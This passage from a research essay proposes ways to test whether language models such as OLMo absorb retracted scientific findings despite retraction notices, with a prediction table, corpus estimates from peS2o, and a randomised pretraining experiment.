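Mayne suggested looking for natural examples in the training data of OLMo, a family of models whose developers publish the text they train on. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) gives one example of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct confidently repeating an invalidated scientific claim. Researchers can search the training data for text about that claim and check whether any copy of the paper carried a retraction notice.

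A full study would begin with papers retracted because their findings were unreliable. Researchers would search the whole training corpus for each paper and its finding, sort the papers by what they found, and ask the model whether each finding is true. The two explanations predict different rates of agreement:

| What the corpus contains | If the model neglects notices | If the model heeds notices |
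|---|---|---|
| Neither the paper nor its finding | Baseline | Baseline |
| Only copies without a notice | Above baseline | Above baseline |
| Only copies with a notice | Above baseline | At or below baseline |
| Copies with a notice, and other text stating that the finding is wrong | Lower than with notices alone | At or below baseline |

Testing the model before and after its assistant training would separate the effect of the corpus from any caution that it learned later.

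No published study appears to have done this, although *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* took a first step by estimating that peS2o contains about 12,229 of the 38,422 retracted papers it searched for. If 27% of those were retracted for errors or unreliable results, about 3,300 would be suitable. Detecting a difference between 50% and 60% agreement would take about 390 papers in each group, so there may be enough papers, depending on how many appear only with a notice.

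Text elsewhere that repeats the finding will be harder to rule out. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* also reports that an attempt to count the papers in peS2o that cite retracted work failed because the collection has almost no reference lists. In a separate sample of 397 retracted papers, 53% had at least one citation from a year or more after the retraction. A model could therefore learn a retracted finding from a later paper that mentions it without warning that it was retracted.

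Researchers could make a simpler comparison without access to the corpus by asking a model about papers retracted in the year before its training data ended and similar papers retracted in the year after. The model could have read retraction notices only for the first group. If it endorsed both groups' findings equally often, the notices would have had little effect, though possibly because the model had seen too few of them.

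A randomised experiment would be more convincing, because papers that attract a lot of commentary also differ from obscure ones in other ways. Researchers could write papers with invented findings and add them to OLMo's data late in pretraining, randomly assigning each finding to appear with a retraction notice, without one, or in a paper that plainly rejects it. They could also vary the number of copies from a handful to several thousand to test whether negation neglect occurs at the level of repetition found in ordinary training data.
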